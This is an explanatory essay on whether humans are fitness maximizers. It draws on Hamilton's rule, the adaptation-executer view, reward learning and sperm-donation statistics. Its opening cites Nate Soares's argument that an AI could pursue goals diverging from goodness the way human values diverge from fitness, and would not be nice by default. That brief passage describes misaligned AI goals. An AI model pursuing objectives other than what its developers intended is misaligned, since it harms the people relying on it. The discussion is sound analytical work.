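# Are Humans Fitness Maximizers? What the Enjoyment of Art and Food Shows

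## What would it mean for a person to maximize genetic fitness?

In evolutionary biology, inclusive genetic fitness measures how far an individual's traits spread its genes, through its own offspring and through its effects on the offspring of relatives, with closer relatives counting for more. A fitness maximizer chooses whatever it expects to raise its inclusive genetic fitness most, and gives up anything else for it. People might seem to be fitness maximizers because natural selection built human bodies and brains from genes that did well by this measure over many thousands of generations. On that view, whatever else people seem to want, such as good food, music, sex or the company of their children, is an indirect way of pursuing fitness.

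Nate Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), he wrote that humans do not literally optimize for inclusive genetic fitness and regularly trade it off against other things they value. His main example was the enjoyment of art and fine food, which he doubted anyone would give up for a better fitness calculator.

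He separated this claim from two others about AI. The first was that if an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way that human values include genetic fitness, the future would not be particularly good. The second was that not every intelligent system ends up being nice, so AIs would not by default leave humanity a significant share of the universe in a spirit of cooperation. A reader can accept the claim about humans and reject both of the others, because whether a person would give up music for more grandchildren does not depend on anything about AI.

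Soares hoped that the claim about humans would be uncontroversial, but some readers disputed it. One commenter under his post called it "basically wrong". Another, Shoshannah Tekofsky, responded with an essay, *Deprecated: Some humans are fitness maximizers*, but withdrew it after other readers persuaded her that she was using "optimizer" in a looser, everyday sense. Much of the disagreement was therefore about what words meant, so the terms need to be defined first.

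### Selection, relatedness and Hamilton's rule

People carry two copies of most genes, one from each parent, and many genes exist in more than one variant. A hundred people carry two hundred copies of such a gene. If twenty of those copies are one variant, that variant has a frequency of 10 per cent. Natural selection is the change in these frequencies that happens because some variants lead their carriers to leave more offspring than others.

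Hannah Rubin (2024), in *Inclusive Fitness and Kin Selection*, gives a standard equation for the process. Write x for the frequency of a trait, f for its fitness and f̄ for the average fitness in the population. The rate at which the trait spreads is then

dx/dt = x(f − f̄)

Fitness is relative: a heritable trait becomes more common only if its carriers average more children than the population as a whole. If they average four children and the population averages five, the trait becomes less common. A person who wanted to maximize fitness would therefore have to want a larger share of the gene pool, which is not quite the same as wanting a large family.

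Counting an individual's own children also leaves something out. Vervet monkeys give alarm calls that draw a predator's attention to the caller, and worker bees spend their lives on other bees' young and have none themselves. The biologist William Hamilton explained in 1964 how such behaviour can evolve. Relatives tend to carry copies of the same variants, so a gene that makes its carriers help relatives can spread even while it costs the helpers offspring. According to Hamilton's rule, selection favours the help when

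rB > C

where C is the number of offspring the helper gives up, B is the number of extra offspring the recipient gains, and r is the relatedness between the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* lists the usual values of r: one-half for full siblings and for parent and child, one-quarter for grandparent and grandchild, one-eighth for first cousins.

Suppose a woman forgoes one child, and the food and time she saves let her sister have three extra children. Then rB is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and C is 1, so selection favours a gene that disposes people to make this sacrifice. With only two extra children the sacrifice would break even, and with one, selection would act against the gene. If the woman helped a first cousin instead, the cousin would need to have more than eight extra children for selection to favour the gene. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane used to joke that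 he would lay down his life for two brothers or eight cousins, which are the break-even numbers.

Inclusive fitness turns the same reasoning into a score. Rubin quotes Hamilton's method for calculating it, which starts with the number of offspring an individual has, then strips and augments that number. If a woman has three children but could not have raised one of them without her brother's help, we strip out that child. If her own help allowed her brother to have one more child than he would have had, we add that child, multiplied by r. Her inclusive fitness is 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5. People often forget the stripping, and then the child who exists thanks to the brother is counted twice, in full for the mother and by half for him. The method also assumes that such effects can be added together, which is not true of every kind of cooperation.

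Relatedness, or r, measures shared variation within the breeding population, which is why it is one-half for a sister even though human beings share nearly all their DNA. Even chimpanzees share 95 per cent of a person's genes, as Eliezer Yudkowsky remarks in *Thou Art Godshatter*, an essay on why evolution left people with many desires instead of one. Rubin defines r as the chance that the other party has a trait given that you have it, minus the chance that they have it given that you do not. For a gene that everyone carries, r is 1 − 1 = 0, and help cannot make the gene any more common. If you carry one copy of a rare variant, your sister has about an even chance of having inherited it too, whereas if you lack it she almost certainly lacks it as well, so r is about one-half.

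Total shared DNA is the wrong measure of r, because a gene for helping everybody alike benefits rival variants as often as copies of itself. The helpers lose some of their own reproduction while everyone gains equally, so the gene's frequency falls. If total shared DNA were the right measure, r would be close to 1 even between strangers, and people ought to give up a child whenever that would let a stranger have two. One commenter under Soares's post used similar reasoning to argue that a proper fitness maximizer would look after the whole species.

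### Adaptations and the conditions that shaped them

Hamilton's rule doesn't require the helper to know about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on biological altruism gives the example of birds that care for whatever young are in their nest. Cuckoos exploit this habit by laying their eggs in other birds' nests, but the young are usually the bird's own offspring, so the habit satisfies the rule without the bird calculating r or even being able to recognize kin.

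The bird's habit is an adaptation, meaning a trait that exists because its effects helped ancestors reproduce. A by-product is a trait that has no function of its own and comes along with an adaptation. Blood, for example, is red because haemoglobin, which carries oxygen, is red, but the colour itself has no function. Tooby and Cosmides (2005), in *Conceptual Foundations of Evolutionary Psychology*, credit the biologist George Williams with strict standards, published in 1966, for telling adaptations from by-products and noise. Williams also distinguished what a trait is useful for now from what it evolved to do. Noses hold up spectacles but didn't evolve to do so. A trait that no longer helps anyone reproduce can still be an adaptation, because the word refers to the trait's history.

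That history took place in an ancestral environment, the past conditions under which selection produced the adaptation in question. Psychologists often call this the "environment of evolutionary adaptedness", a phrase that goes back to John Bowlby in 1969. According to *Sense and Nonsense* (Laland, 2002), they generally meant the world of Stone Age hunter-gatherers. It is safer to define this environment separately for each adaptation, because the conditions that gave animals a fear of falling are much older than the ones that gave humans language.

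Tooby and Cosmides argue that selection can build a complex adaptation only if the same cause and effect recur over large areas and for many generations. Adaptations therefore fit the lasting features of the ancestral world, not the particular situation of someone alive today. They contrast this with the idea that behaviour is "the fitness striving of individuals". In an earlier paper (1990), they wrote that a person's psychological adaptations meet the present "only as a version of the past".

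They quoted a biologist who disagreed, Austin Hughes, who had argued in 1987 that past advantage is a weak explanation for present behaviour and that biological explanations should look to what a behaviour contributes to inclusive fitness now. The dispute is testable. Hughes's approach is of much use only if present behaviour correlates with present fitness, whereas the other view implies that people will do things that used to raise fitness and no longer do. But even a perfect correlation would not show what people are aiming at, since a nesting bird usually helps spread its genes without having any view about them.

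### What "maximizer" can mean

On the most demanding reading, a maximizer is someone who attains the highest fitness open to them. No other available course of action would have spread their genes further, so a single missed opportunity is enough to disqualify them. Presumably nobody has ever met this standard. That is not very interesting, though, because the standard also rules out agents that are plainly maximizers. A commenter on Tekofsky's essay gave the example of a chess program whose only goal is to win. If a stronger program beats it, some of its moves were bad, but it would be odd to conclude that it was trying to do something other than win.

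When biologists speak of maximizing, they usually mean that organisms behave as if they were aiming at inclusive fitness, and Rubin reports that biology students commonly learn this as a principle. The organism's motives are irrelevant, and even a sterile ant can qualify. Behaviour that matches the predictions of a fitness-maximizing model supports the claim, especially if the match holds in conditions that the organism's ancestors never met. Regular and predictable departures from the model count against it. Paternotte (2020), in *Social evolution and the individual-as-maximising-agent analogy*, distinguishes whether selection tends to maximize something from whether it produces individuals that act as if they maximized something. Neither implies the other, and whether selection has a target at all is disputed. Relatedness, as evolutionary models use it, is a statistic about a whole population,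 so Rubin doubts that inclusive fitness is usually a property of an individual. She does not think this rules out as-if talk, which is only an analogy, but it is a reason to be careful about reading a goal into the mathematics.

In a third sense, a person maximizes fitness by using whatever abilities they have for that single aim. Such a bounded maximizer has limited knowledge, computing power and options, so it will miss a lot, but it will keep looking. Another commenter on Tekofsky's essay thought the interesting mark of an optimizer was an "ongoing, open-ended, creative" search for further ways to increase the quantity it is after. Evidence of such a search would show up in what people think about and spend money on. Parents search this way a little when they lie awake going through the things that might hurt their children. A maximizer would do it in every area of life, and would look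 just as hard for unusual ways of having more descendants. If people know about large, easy opportunities to do so and don't take them, that is evidence that they aren't maximizers. Limited brainpower can explain why a person didn't think of such an opportunity, but it hardly explains ignoring one after someone has pointed it out.

Finally, a maximizer may be someone for whom fitness is the only final value, that is, the only thing they want for its own sake. Tekofsky describes a student who spends every waking moment studying or keeping fit to study, except for one evening a week with a romantic partner. We would ordinarily say this student is optimizing for grades, but in the strict sense they are not, unless the evening helps their grades, because they will accept slightly worse grades for something else. Likewise, a person who arranges their whole life around having a big family, but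 also wants the children to be happy even if that means having fewer of them, has at least two final values.

It is hard to establish that someone has a single final value, since an ingenious person can explain almost any activity as a means to having descendants. Some evidence comes from whom a person cares about, how much, and when. Tekofsky reported that during her first pregnancy she began to experience herself as part of an organism stretching across generations, with her own needs secondary to those of the bloodline, and she had taken this for a drive toward inclusive fitness. A commenter replied that someone with that drive would have felt the same way before the pregnancy, though less strongly, about her cousins and their children. By Hamilton's measure of relatedness, a cousin (one-eighth) should matter a quarter as much as a child (one-half). A feeling that begins with the first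 baby looks much more like evolved maternal love. The reply seems right, and it does not belittle the feeling. The love may well exist because of selection without fitness being the mother's reason for anything she does.

What people say about their motives is weaker evidence than what they do when fitness conflicts with their other wants. Martin Randall, another commenter under Soares's post, pointed out that even true fitness maximizers would mostly deny that they were, in public and perhaps to themselves, if admitting it put off friends and mates.

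### The corrected-belief test

Someone whose sole aim is fitness could still pursue it badly out of ignorance. A comment on Tekofsky's essay offers a good way to tell such a person from someone who isn't a maximizer at all. The commenter imagines a man of average intelligence whom a freak mutation turns into a literal fitness maximizer. He decides that the way to have the most babies is to have unprotected sex with someone new every night. Then somebody tells him that donating to a sperm clinic would produce far more. If he immediately gives up sex and saves all his sperm for the clinic, the commenter still counts him as a maximizer: "His cognitive skills are weak, but his motivation is flawless." If he believes the news but carries on as before, he has some other aim, either instead of fitness or alongside it.

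The test works because people want something as a means only while they believe it serves their end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* gives the example of a person who wants an espresso and believes that the best place to get one is a bar on Main Street, so they want to go there. If they learn that the bar has closed, they no longer want to go to Main Street, but they still want an espresso. If a person still wants something after learning that it no longer serves a further end, they didn't want it merely as a means to that end. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky applies this reasoning to eating, arguing that an agent that ate fatty food only because fat led to descendants would stop eating it on learning that it no longer did.

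The test works on real people only if they believe the correction, and many sensible people distrust strangers with surprising advice about their reproductive lives. The new course must also be better for fitness after all its drawbacks are counted. In the comments under Soares's post, someone suggested that a rich woman bent on fitness could pay many other women to bear her children. Tekofsky replied that public outrage might fall on the woman and then on the children, and cancel much of the gain. That is a fair objection to that example, but it has less force where the better option is legal, cheap and private.

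Tekofsky also held that fear can stop a person from doing what they know to be best, and that such a person may still be optimizing over the options available to them. This too is reasonable up to a point. But a maximizer with a crippling fear would see it as an obstacle and try to overcome it or work around it. If the person is content to keep the fear, it doesn't support the claim that they are a maximizer.

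The correction should also matter to fitness and to little else. Quitting smoking after learning about lung cancer doesn't show what a person's aims are, because healthy lungs are useful for almost any aim. A better test uses information that is relevant to how many descendants a person will have but hardly relevant to their comfort, health, money or reputation. One failure to respond to such information might still be due to distrust or inertia. Repeated failures by many people who understand the facts and would risk little by acting on them are much harder to explain as error.

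## Why did natural selection build tastes and drives instead of a wish for fitness?

Natural selection favours whatever spreads genes, but it produced people who get hungry, fall in love and dote on babies rather than people who want to spread their genes. Most people have never heard of inclusive fitness. The way genes influence behaviour helps explain why selection produced these drives instead of a wish for fitness.

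### From genes to wants

Genes influence behaviour by helping to build the body and brain, mostly long before a particular decision arises, so they cannot respond to the decision itself. In simple organisms the result may be a fixed response, such as growing toward light. *Willpower, Human and Machine*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, contrasts this with animals that have drives, such as hunger, and learn how to satisfy them. The blogger opens his fridge and eats a slice of Swiss cheese because he is hungry and has worked out that this will help, not because he has an inborn tendency to do it.

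Drives depend on reward signals, brain events that make an animal more likely to repeat what it has just done. Genes can wire a brain so that certain things set off these signals, such as food in an empty stomach or the touch of a mate. The animal has to be able to detect these things at the time, and they must have been associated with leaving offspring in the past, because otherwise the genes for the wiring would not have spread. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky describes the signals as close to behaviour but far from fitness. An animal that eats well in autumn because the food tastes good can store fat, live through the winter, mate in spring and have young in summer, without knowing that eating helps bring this about.

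The animal then learns which prey is tastiest and where to catch it, and repeats whatever brought the reward. Much later, human ancestors became able to plan, and they planned how to get the things they already wanted. A hunter can organize a week's expedition for meat without knowing why meat is worth having.

Incest avoidance is a good human example of this process. The children of close relatives are more likely to inherit two copies of a harmful gene variant, so selection favoured people who didn't mate with their siblings. People can't see relatedness, but a small child can detect who is around every day, and among hunter-gatherers those companions were often close kin. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, describe an apparent mechanism that uses this cue, in which close contact in the first years of life dampens sexual interest later. Israeli kibbutzim raised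 unrelated children together in small groups from an early age, and these children grew up with little sexual interest in one another, even though they were suitable mates. Presumably they knew they weren't siblings. If the aversion had been a means to healthier children, that knowledge should have removed it, but it didn't.

In their 1992 essay *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, Tooby and Cosmides wrote that "individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers." An adaptation-executer follows its evolved drives whether or not they now raise its fitness. The longer quotation in LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* explains that this is because selection cannot fit an individual's behaviour to the specific situation it is in.

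Yudkowsky took up the phrase in *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007) and explained it with a screwdriver. A designer made the screwdriver to turn screws, but that purpose was in the designer's mind, not in the screwdriver. If you try a Phillips screwdriver on a flat-head screw, it won't reshape itself to fit. He therefore separates a thing's cause, its shape, its consequences and its meaning to its user, and applies the distinction to taste buds.

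Sexual desire evolved because, over a long history, people who felt it left more children than people who didn't. It depends on circuitry that responds to bodies, touch and so on. Today it often leads to no child because the couple used contraception, and what it means to them is up to them. Only the circuitry and the meaning are in the couple themselves. The evolutionary history explains why they feel the desire, but it isn't another, hidden desire.

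### Could a mind run on a wish for fitness alone?

Some writers hold that selection could not have built a fitness-seeking mind even with unlimited time. Robin Dunbar, who studies the evolution of social behaviour, suggested that societies differ because people apply a single "deep structure rule", such as maximizing the number of offspring they rear to maturity, to different conditions. In *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* (1990), the anthropologist Donald Symons replied that such a rule cannot exist, citing a 1987 argument by Cosmides and Tooby. He compared such a rule to a chess program consisting only of the rule "win".

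A chess program can't choose its first move from the rule "win" alone. It also needs the rules for how the pieces move and some way to tell a strong position from a weak one. Similarly, nobody can work out from "rear as many offspring as you can" alone whether to eat a strange berry, trust a neighbour or run from a noise in the bushes. The answers to these questions have very little in common, so a mind needs a good deal of equipment for each kind of problem.

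However, a program can have plenty of such equipment and still have winning as its only goal. *Thou Art Godshatter* imagines an animal designed the same way, born with fitness as its only goal and with knowledge of what usually leads to fitness. Yudkowsky argues that it would eat even without hunger, which some people doubt, as long as it knew that starving animals leave no offspring. It would also be curious, because it would be born knowing that investigating things tends to improve fitness.

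Yudkowsky concludes that a pure fitness-seeker is possible in principle, and he seems to be right. Symons's comparison rules out only a mind that has the goal but no equipment for pursuing it. But a pure fitness-seeker would need an enormous library of knowledge, covering such things as helping people who are likely to return the favour and advertising one's quality through displays that a weaker rival couldn't manage. Biologists only worked these out in the last century. Without such knowledge, Yudkowsky says, an agent that set out to maximize its fitness "would fall flat on its face".

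### Did our ancestors have anything like the concept?

Selection didn't produce a wish for inclusive fitness partly because our ancestors had no such concept. Darwin published his theory in 1859, and Hamilton published his in 1964. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, made this argument in the comments under Soares's post. Genes affect how people learn and what they find rewarding, and people then form their values during their lives. Selection therefore could not favour rewards that made people value a concept none of them had. Pope thought it would be an enormous coincidence if rewards that had evolved for other reasons also made people care about fitness as soon as they read about it.

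Another commenter, James Payor, disagreed. He thought that ancestral humans did have a sense of something like "multitude of my descendants" or "power of my family", and said that he had some of these values himself. He is probably right. In Genesis, God promises Abraham descendants as numerous as the stars, which suggests that people wanted many descendants.

A wish for many descendants is a much better guide to fitness than a liking for any particular food, but it isn't a wish for fitness. People who count their descendants leave out nieces and nephews. They may be as pleased with a great-grandchild as with a child, although a great-grandchild counts for only a quarter as much by Hamilton's measure. People who care about the family name may ignore their daughters' children and be satisfied with an adopted heir. Pope replied to Payor that ancestral humans had concepts related to inclusive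 fitness but not the concept itself, and that the difference matters in modern situations such as donating as much as possible to sperm banks. He added that people are more likely to value these older concepts than fitness.

That reply is only a partial answer. The missing concept explains why nobody evolved a wish for inclusive fitness as Hamilton defined it. But someone who wanted only to have as many descendants as possible would also be very interested in sperm banks, and people may have had the idea of descendants for a very long time. Other obstacles must explain why the wish for descendants remained one wish among many.

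### Births are a poor teacher

If a brain found only the arrival of a new baby rewarding, it would have to learn everything else from that reward, including what to eat. Someone who makes ten food choices a day makes about 110,000 in thirty years. If that person has six children in that time, the brain gets one reward for roughly every 18,000 choices. Each birth also comes about nine months, or some 2,700 food choices, after conception, and nothing about the baby shows which of those meals helped. Even then the reward would be premature, because a child adds little to its parents' fitness if it dies young or never has children. A reward signal for food, by contrast, responds to every choice within minutes.

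Pope argued in his exchange with Payor that differences in fitness take so long to appear that any reward for them would be very sparse and would rarely influence what an organism thinks.

Selection can succeed where the individual fails because it combines the results of many lives. A gene variant might slightly improve its carriers' choice of food and so give them 1 per cent more children. If people average five children, that is one extra child for every twenty carriers, which no family would notice. But if the advantage lasts, and we ignore chance, the variant can rise from 1 per cent of the gene's copies in the population to 99 per cent in about 920 generations, or 23,000 years at 25 years per generation. The descendants inherit a slightly better appetite without any record of the births and deaths that improved it.

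This argument applies to an animal that has to learn from births. It applies less to an animal that can reason, since a woman who wants grandchildren can see that feeding her daughter will help without waiting for a grandchild to be born. If the wish were inborn, she could work out much of how to fulfill it by reasoning. But genes would then have to attach the desire to the right idea.

### Why genes can't easily attach a reward to an idea

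Alex Turner (2022), in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, argues that it is very hard for genes to tie a feeling to an idea that people learn after birth, such as death or family. It isn't settled in advance which nerve cells will carry such an idea, so genes can't specify a circuit that runs from the idea of death to a feeling of fear. But the cells that carry signals from the retina are in a predictable place, so genes could build a circuit that responds to a cute face and sets off a reward.

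Turner doubts that genes can find an idea by its location in the brain, even if ideas, like the areas that detect edges and shapes, end up in much the same place in most people. People who are blind from birth develop very different functional areas, so a circuit wired to the usual place for the idea of a person would miss it in their brains. If caring about others depended on that circuit, they would lack something important, and Turner doesn't believe they do. He put the chance that genes can directly access several interesting mental events at about 4 per cent, raised it to 8 after a conversation, and later lowered it to 3.

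These are one person's guesses, and commenters gave two good reasons to think the difficulty is smaller than it looks. One pointed out that organisms without nerve cells seek food and avoid danger. When more capable brains evolved, the body already had systems for regulating such things, so the new brain could take its goals from bodily states such as hunger. On this view, genes can get people to love their families or want sex without finding any ideas in the brain.

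Another commenter described what he called proxy matching, in which a simple inborn circuit picks out roughly the right thing during a critical period of development and a learned circuit gradually takes over. Imprinting in young birds works like this, and it fails in a predictable way, as when a hatchling imprints on a human. The sexual aversion between people raised together as children looks similar. Genes don't have to encode the concept of a sibling if growing up together can serve as a proxy for it.

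Turner's critics seem to have shown that genes can do a lot to steer people toward loving their families, but the methods genes use for this don't help much with a wish for fitness. Chicks can see their mother in the first days of their lives, and hunger goes with a particular state of the body, but a person's share of the gene pool can't be seen or felt at any age. The total number of a person's descendants is nearly as hard to detect, since most of them will be born after the person dies. Parents can see, hear and smell a baby, so it isn't surprising that people evolved strong feelings about babies.

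### Rebuilding a mind that already works

Even if a mutation had produced an inborn wish for fitness, the wish would have arisen in a mind that already had other wants. Learning from rewards is millions of years older than human planning. According to *Thou Art Godshatter*, when planning evolved, using it to get the existing rewards was a far simpler change than building a fitness-seeker from scratch. Selection works by small changes that must each be useful in the generation that has them, so it couldn't throw out the old system and write its lessons down as facts, as a human engineer might have. Yudkowsky mentions the human retina, which is built backward, as another design that no engineer would have chosen.

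A wish for fitness would have had to replace the older drives through intermediate steps. A mutation that removed hunger before people had both the wish for fitness and the necessary knowledge about food would have starved its carriers. A mutation that added the wish and left the old drives alone would have been safer but added little. Before reliable contraception, people who followed their lust and then loved the resulting babies were already reproducing. The new wish would have helped only where the drives led to behavior that reduced fitness and the person knew enough to do better.

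Tekofsky argued in a comment on Soares's post that contraception has made selection act directly on the desire for children, since people who want only sex can now have it without them. She expected this to take a few generations, which sounds too quick, but she is right about the direction if the desire for children is partly heritable. Scientific American's *Evolution of the Mind* reports that selection can radically alter when and how much a population reproduces in as few as 18 generations, or about 450 years for humans. Still, a stronger desire for children would be another drive rather than a wish for fitness, since people who have it could be entirely indifferent to their cousins' fertility and to sperm banks.

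### The dispute over adaptive behaviour

In the 1980s, researchers who applied Darwin's theory to human behaviour disagreed about what to measure. Prominent figures such as Richard Alexander, Laura Betzig, Paul Turke and Dunbar studied whether people's present behaviour helps them reproduce. A typical study compared how many children people had. Napoleon Chagnon found that among the Yanomamö of the Amazon, men who had killed had more children on average than men of the same age who hadn't. J. H. and S. J. Crook studied Tibetan marriages in which one woman has several husbands, and concluded that the arrangement raised fitness in some conditions. They wrote that on a Darwinian view people try "consciously or unconsciously to optimize their reproductive success".

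Symons thought it was a mistake to identify adaptations by counting children, because the evidence for an adaptation has to be evidence of design. We can tell that the lens of the eye is for focusing light by examining how well it does so, without counting the children of people with good and bad lenses. Counting can also give the wrong answer. Even if fever evolved to fight infection, the people with the highest fevers may well have the fewest children, because they were the most seriously ill. Tooby and Cosmides agreed with Symons, and where behaviour does match present fitness, they thought the match still needed explaining.

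Symons's most vivid case is smoking among the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa who had only recently come across tobacco and cannabis. The anthropologist Robert Bailey reported in 1985 that about half the men and a third of the women smoked, with devastating effects on their health. He had known Efe to spend eleven hours in a day, nine walking to and from a village and two working there, to get enough tobacco and cannabis to last twelve hours. Heavy smokers also gave up many chances to earn food and goods. Men who smoked tended to have less wealth, and men with more wealth were more likely to obtain wives. These two correlations don't prove that smokers had fewer wives, but it is hard to believe that smoking was good for their fitness.

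The Efe smokers are a problem for the view that people are fitness maximizers, and Symons complained that his opponents tended to respond to such problems by looking for some hidden benefit. The smoking is not a problem if people are adaptation-executers, because the drugs act on brain mechanisms that evolved without them. Studying how the drugs affect those mechanisms may reveal something about them.

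Symons also quotes a better argument from Turke than the invented benefits of smoking. Turke argued that consciousness lets people imagine scenarios and combine information from more specialized mechanisms, and he thought it evolved to deal with the new social conditions that people have been creating since culture began. If so, human minds are good at handling novelty, and there is no reason to expect people to cope badly outside Stone Age conditions. People get out of the way of trucks, for example, though their ancestors never encountered one. Measuring whether behaviour is adaptive in new conditions would then show how well this general ability serves reproduction.

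Alexander (1990) argued in *Epigenetic Rules and Darwinian Algorithms* that selection acts on mechanisms only through the behaviour they produce, so researchers have to study the behaviour first. He also argued that other people were the part of the environment that mattered most for the human mind, and that this social environment has changed less since the Stone Age than many assume.

Symons objected that Turke's hypothesis was close to a tautology. To whatever extent behaviour is adaptive, something in the brain must make it so, but that doesn't tell us what the something is. Tooby and Cosmides held that even conscious planning relies on sorting new situations into old categories. A truck presumably counts as a large object approaching fast, which people had good reason to avoid long before there were trucks. This seems to be the better account, because it also explains why the Efe would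 trade a day's labour for a day's smoking. An all-purpose planner devoted to fitness should have been able to work out that this was a bad trade. But Alexander's side had a point that the old drives can still serve fitness in new conditions. Symons himself reports Tooby's remark that people can't have behaved too badly for their fitness since the invention of farming, given how many more of them there are.

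The two sides disagreed more about method than about what people want. Alexander wrote that people may seek things like status, which goes with power, which goes with wealth, which goes with the resources for reproduction. They may not consciously want reproductive success, and may even vehemently deny that it is their goal. Such people would maximize fitness in the sense that they behave as if it were their goal. This doesn't make fitness anyone's final value, and it is compatible with a mind that has many drives.

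*Evolution of the Mind* criticizes Symons, Tooby and Cosmides on different grounds. It argues that we know too little about our ancestors' social lives to say which problems their minds evolved to solve, and that human psychology has probably kept evolving since the Stone Age. Both points are reasons for caution about particular adaptations. The kibbutz case, for example, would look weaker if small children in the past had spent their days mostly with non-relatives. But the mind the article describes is even less like a fitness maximizer. It traces lust to ancestors that lived before the first mammals, and the emotions that hold couples together to a much later time, after the human line had split from that of the chimpanzees. It suggests that these evolved separately and now conflict, with no overall calculation of fitness to decide between them.

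## Do people take the chances they have to leave more descendants?

If people were fitness maximizers, it should show most clearly in how they reproduce. Someone might misjudge how a love of music affects their number of descendants, but it's obvious that having more children usually means having more descendants. The corrected-belief test works best on options that are legal, cheap and private, such as sperm donation for men.

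### Sperm donation

A sperm donor fathers children whom other people will bear, feed and educate. Each child inherits half of his genes, so it counts as much toward his fitness as a child he raises himself. A fitness maximizer would pay for this opportunity, but sperm banks pay the donors. Cryos International, one of the largest sperm banks in the world, paid about 65 to 70 euros per sample in 2018 and 2019. Even so, Progress Educational Trust's *Just four percent of sperm donor applicants become donors* reports that demand for donors in Britain exceeds supply and that about half the donor sperm used there comes from abroad. According to *Coping with rejection as a sperm donor* (2025), research has mostly found that donors are motivated by money, curiosity about their sperm quality, and altruism.

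The usual reply is that sperm banks turn nearly everyone away and that the law limits how many children a donor may have. Both points are true. *An analysis of the outcome of 11 712 men applying to be* (Pacey, Pennings and colleagues, 2023) covers every man who applied to Cryos as a donor in Denmark or the United States in 2018 and 2019. All the researchers work for Cryos or sit on its advisory committee. The bank obtained usable samples from 444 of the 11,712 applicants, or 3.79 per cent. The rate was 6.53 per cent in Denmark and 1.03 per cent in the United States.

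About 55 per cent of all applicants to the sperm bank withdrew, stopped answering or failed to turn up, while the bank rejected about 40 per cent because of their health, the quality of their sperm or some other reason they didn't qualify. Of the 4,659 men whose sperm had already passed the test, 2,042 (44 per cent) withdrew or stopped responding at the next step, a medical questionnaire they could fill in at home. Some may have guessed that they would fail on medical grounds, but a man who cared only about passing on his genes would have sent in the form anyway.

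About 8 per cent of the applicants who didn't drop out succeeded. If a successful donor has ten children, an applicant who doesn't drop out will have about 0.8 children on average. That takes some paperwork, a few appointments and a number of samples, whereas raising a child oneself takes nearly twenty years. The low acceptance rate is therefore a poor reason for a fitness maximizer not to apply.

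Legal limits don't support the reply much either. Britain allows a donor's sperm to create up to ten families, and *Feasibility of an altruistic sperm donation program in Canada* (2017) assumed a limit of 25 live births per donor. Either limit would let a donor have several times as many children as most men have. The limits also generally apply only within one country. Donors to the sperm bank Cryos sign a separate consent form for each country where it may use their sperm, and they can limit how many children they are willing to have. A fitness maximizer would sign every form and set no limit.

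Few men apply to donate sperm. Over the two years, Cryos had 5,878 applicants in Denmark, which has roughly a million men of suitable age. Including other banks and other years would raise the total, but applying would still be uncommon. The Canadian study, which modelled unpaid donation, assumed that 15 per cent of the men who knew about the need would be willing to donate and that 3 per cent would come forward for screening. These figures are assumptions, not measurements, but they would be far too low if men were fitness maximizers.

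Men have sensible reasons for not donating sperm. They may dislike the thought of having children they will never know, or worry that one will contact them eighteen years later. These reasons have little to do with fitness. A man whose wife would leave him for donating might lose some future children, but he would have to lose many to offset ten donor-conceived children.

### Eggs and surrogates

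Donating eggs is a much weaker test because it demands far more of the donor, who takes drugs to stimulate her ovaries and then has the eggs collected. *An analysis of the outcome of 2,443 women applying to be donors* (Pacey, Lassen and colleagues, 2026) covers applicants to the Cryos clinic in Florida over the same two years. Only 61 women, or 2.5 per cent, had eggs frozen for use. The clinic turned away about half of the applicants at the outset because it accepted only women aged 18 to 30 who met its limits on height and weight. About 26 per cent dropped out, compared with 61 per cent of the men who applied to Cryos in the United States.

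The reply about low acceptance rates is strongest for egg donation. Most women would not qualify, and the procedure is unpleasant enough to deter people with all sorts of aims. Still, a woman who qualified could donate up to six times and be paid at least $5,000 each time. Each donation would typically go to one recipient, or possibly two. Not every donation leads to a birth, but six donations could easily double the number of children an American woman has. A fitness maximizer who qualified would tolerate a lot of discomfort to have that many more children.

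Surrogacy removes most of the physical limit on how many children a woman can have. In a comment on Soares's post, Ben Pace proposed that a rich woman could pay many others to bear her children. He suspected that many women could have 50 to 100 children this way, and that a few could have tens of thousands. He thought a world of maximizers would have a large market for surrogacy, with poor women pregnant much of the time. Besides the public outrage that Tekofsky predicted, one obstacle is that paid surrogacy is illegal in much of Europe.

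A more modest version of the plan avoids most of these objections. Paid surrogacy is legal in many American states and often costs more than 100,000 dollars, which most people can't afford but a couple with several million dollars can. Such a couple could have four or five extra children without attracting public attention. Rich people do hire surrogates, but mostly because they can't carry a child themselves, and they tend to stop at an ordinary family size even though they could afford nannies for more children.

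Getting relatives to have more children can take even less effort. Thomas Kwa, another commenter, mentioned that a woman bent on inclusive fitness would try to get her male relatives to donate sperm. If one awkward conversation persuades her brother to donate, and he has ten more children as a result, she adds 10 × 0.5 = 5 to her own score by Hamilton's method, as much as if she had borne five more children herself. People do press their siblings to have children, but usually because they want a niece to play with, and they wouldn't know the children conceived from donated sperm.

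### Do small families pay off later?

Ordinary reproduction is a larger test, because nearly everyone takes part. United Nations estimates published in 2024 put the world average at about 2.3 births per woman, down from 3.3 in 1990. A population needs about 2.1 to replace itself, and more than half of all countries were below that.

According to Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002), in *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility*, fertility began to fall in France around the start of the nineteenth century, in most of the rest of Europe and in North America between 1880 and 1920, and in much of Asia, Latin America and the Middle East between 1965 and 1985. The economist David Lam (2003), in *Evolutionary Biology and Rational Choice in Models of Fertility*, wrote that there was perhaps no bigger challenge for any theory of fertility than these declines, because they accompanied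 enormous increases in living standards, which meant people could afford more children.

The best defence of the maximizer hypothesis is that parents are trading quantity for quality. A couple with two healthy, educated children might end up with more descendants than a couple with six neglected ones. Many animals make a similar trade. Birds, for example, adjust the size of their clutches in ways that tend to maximize the number of surviving young. In *When not to have another baby*, the anthropologist Ruth Mace points out that a "Darwinian demon" that reproduced at the maximum rate would not succeed in the real world. Tekofsky argued similarly that people who wait for a better partner or a better income may be trading quantity for quality.

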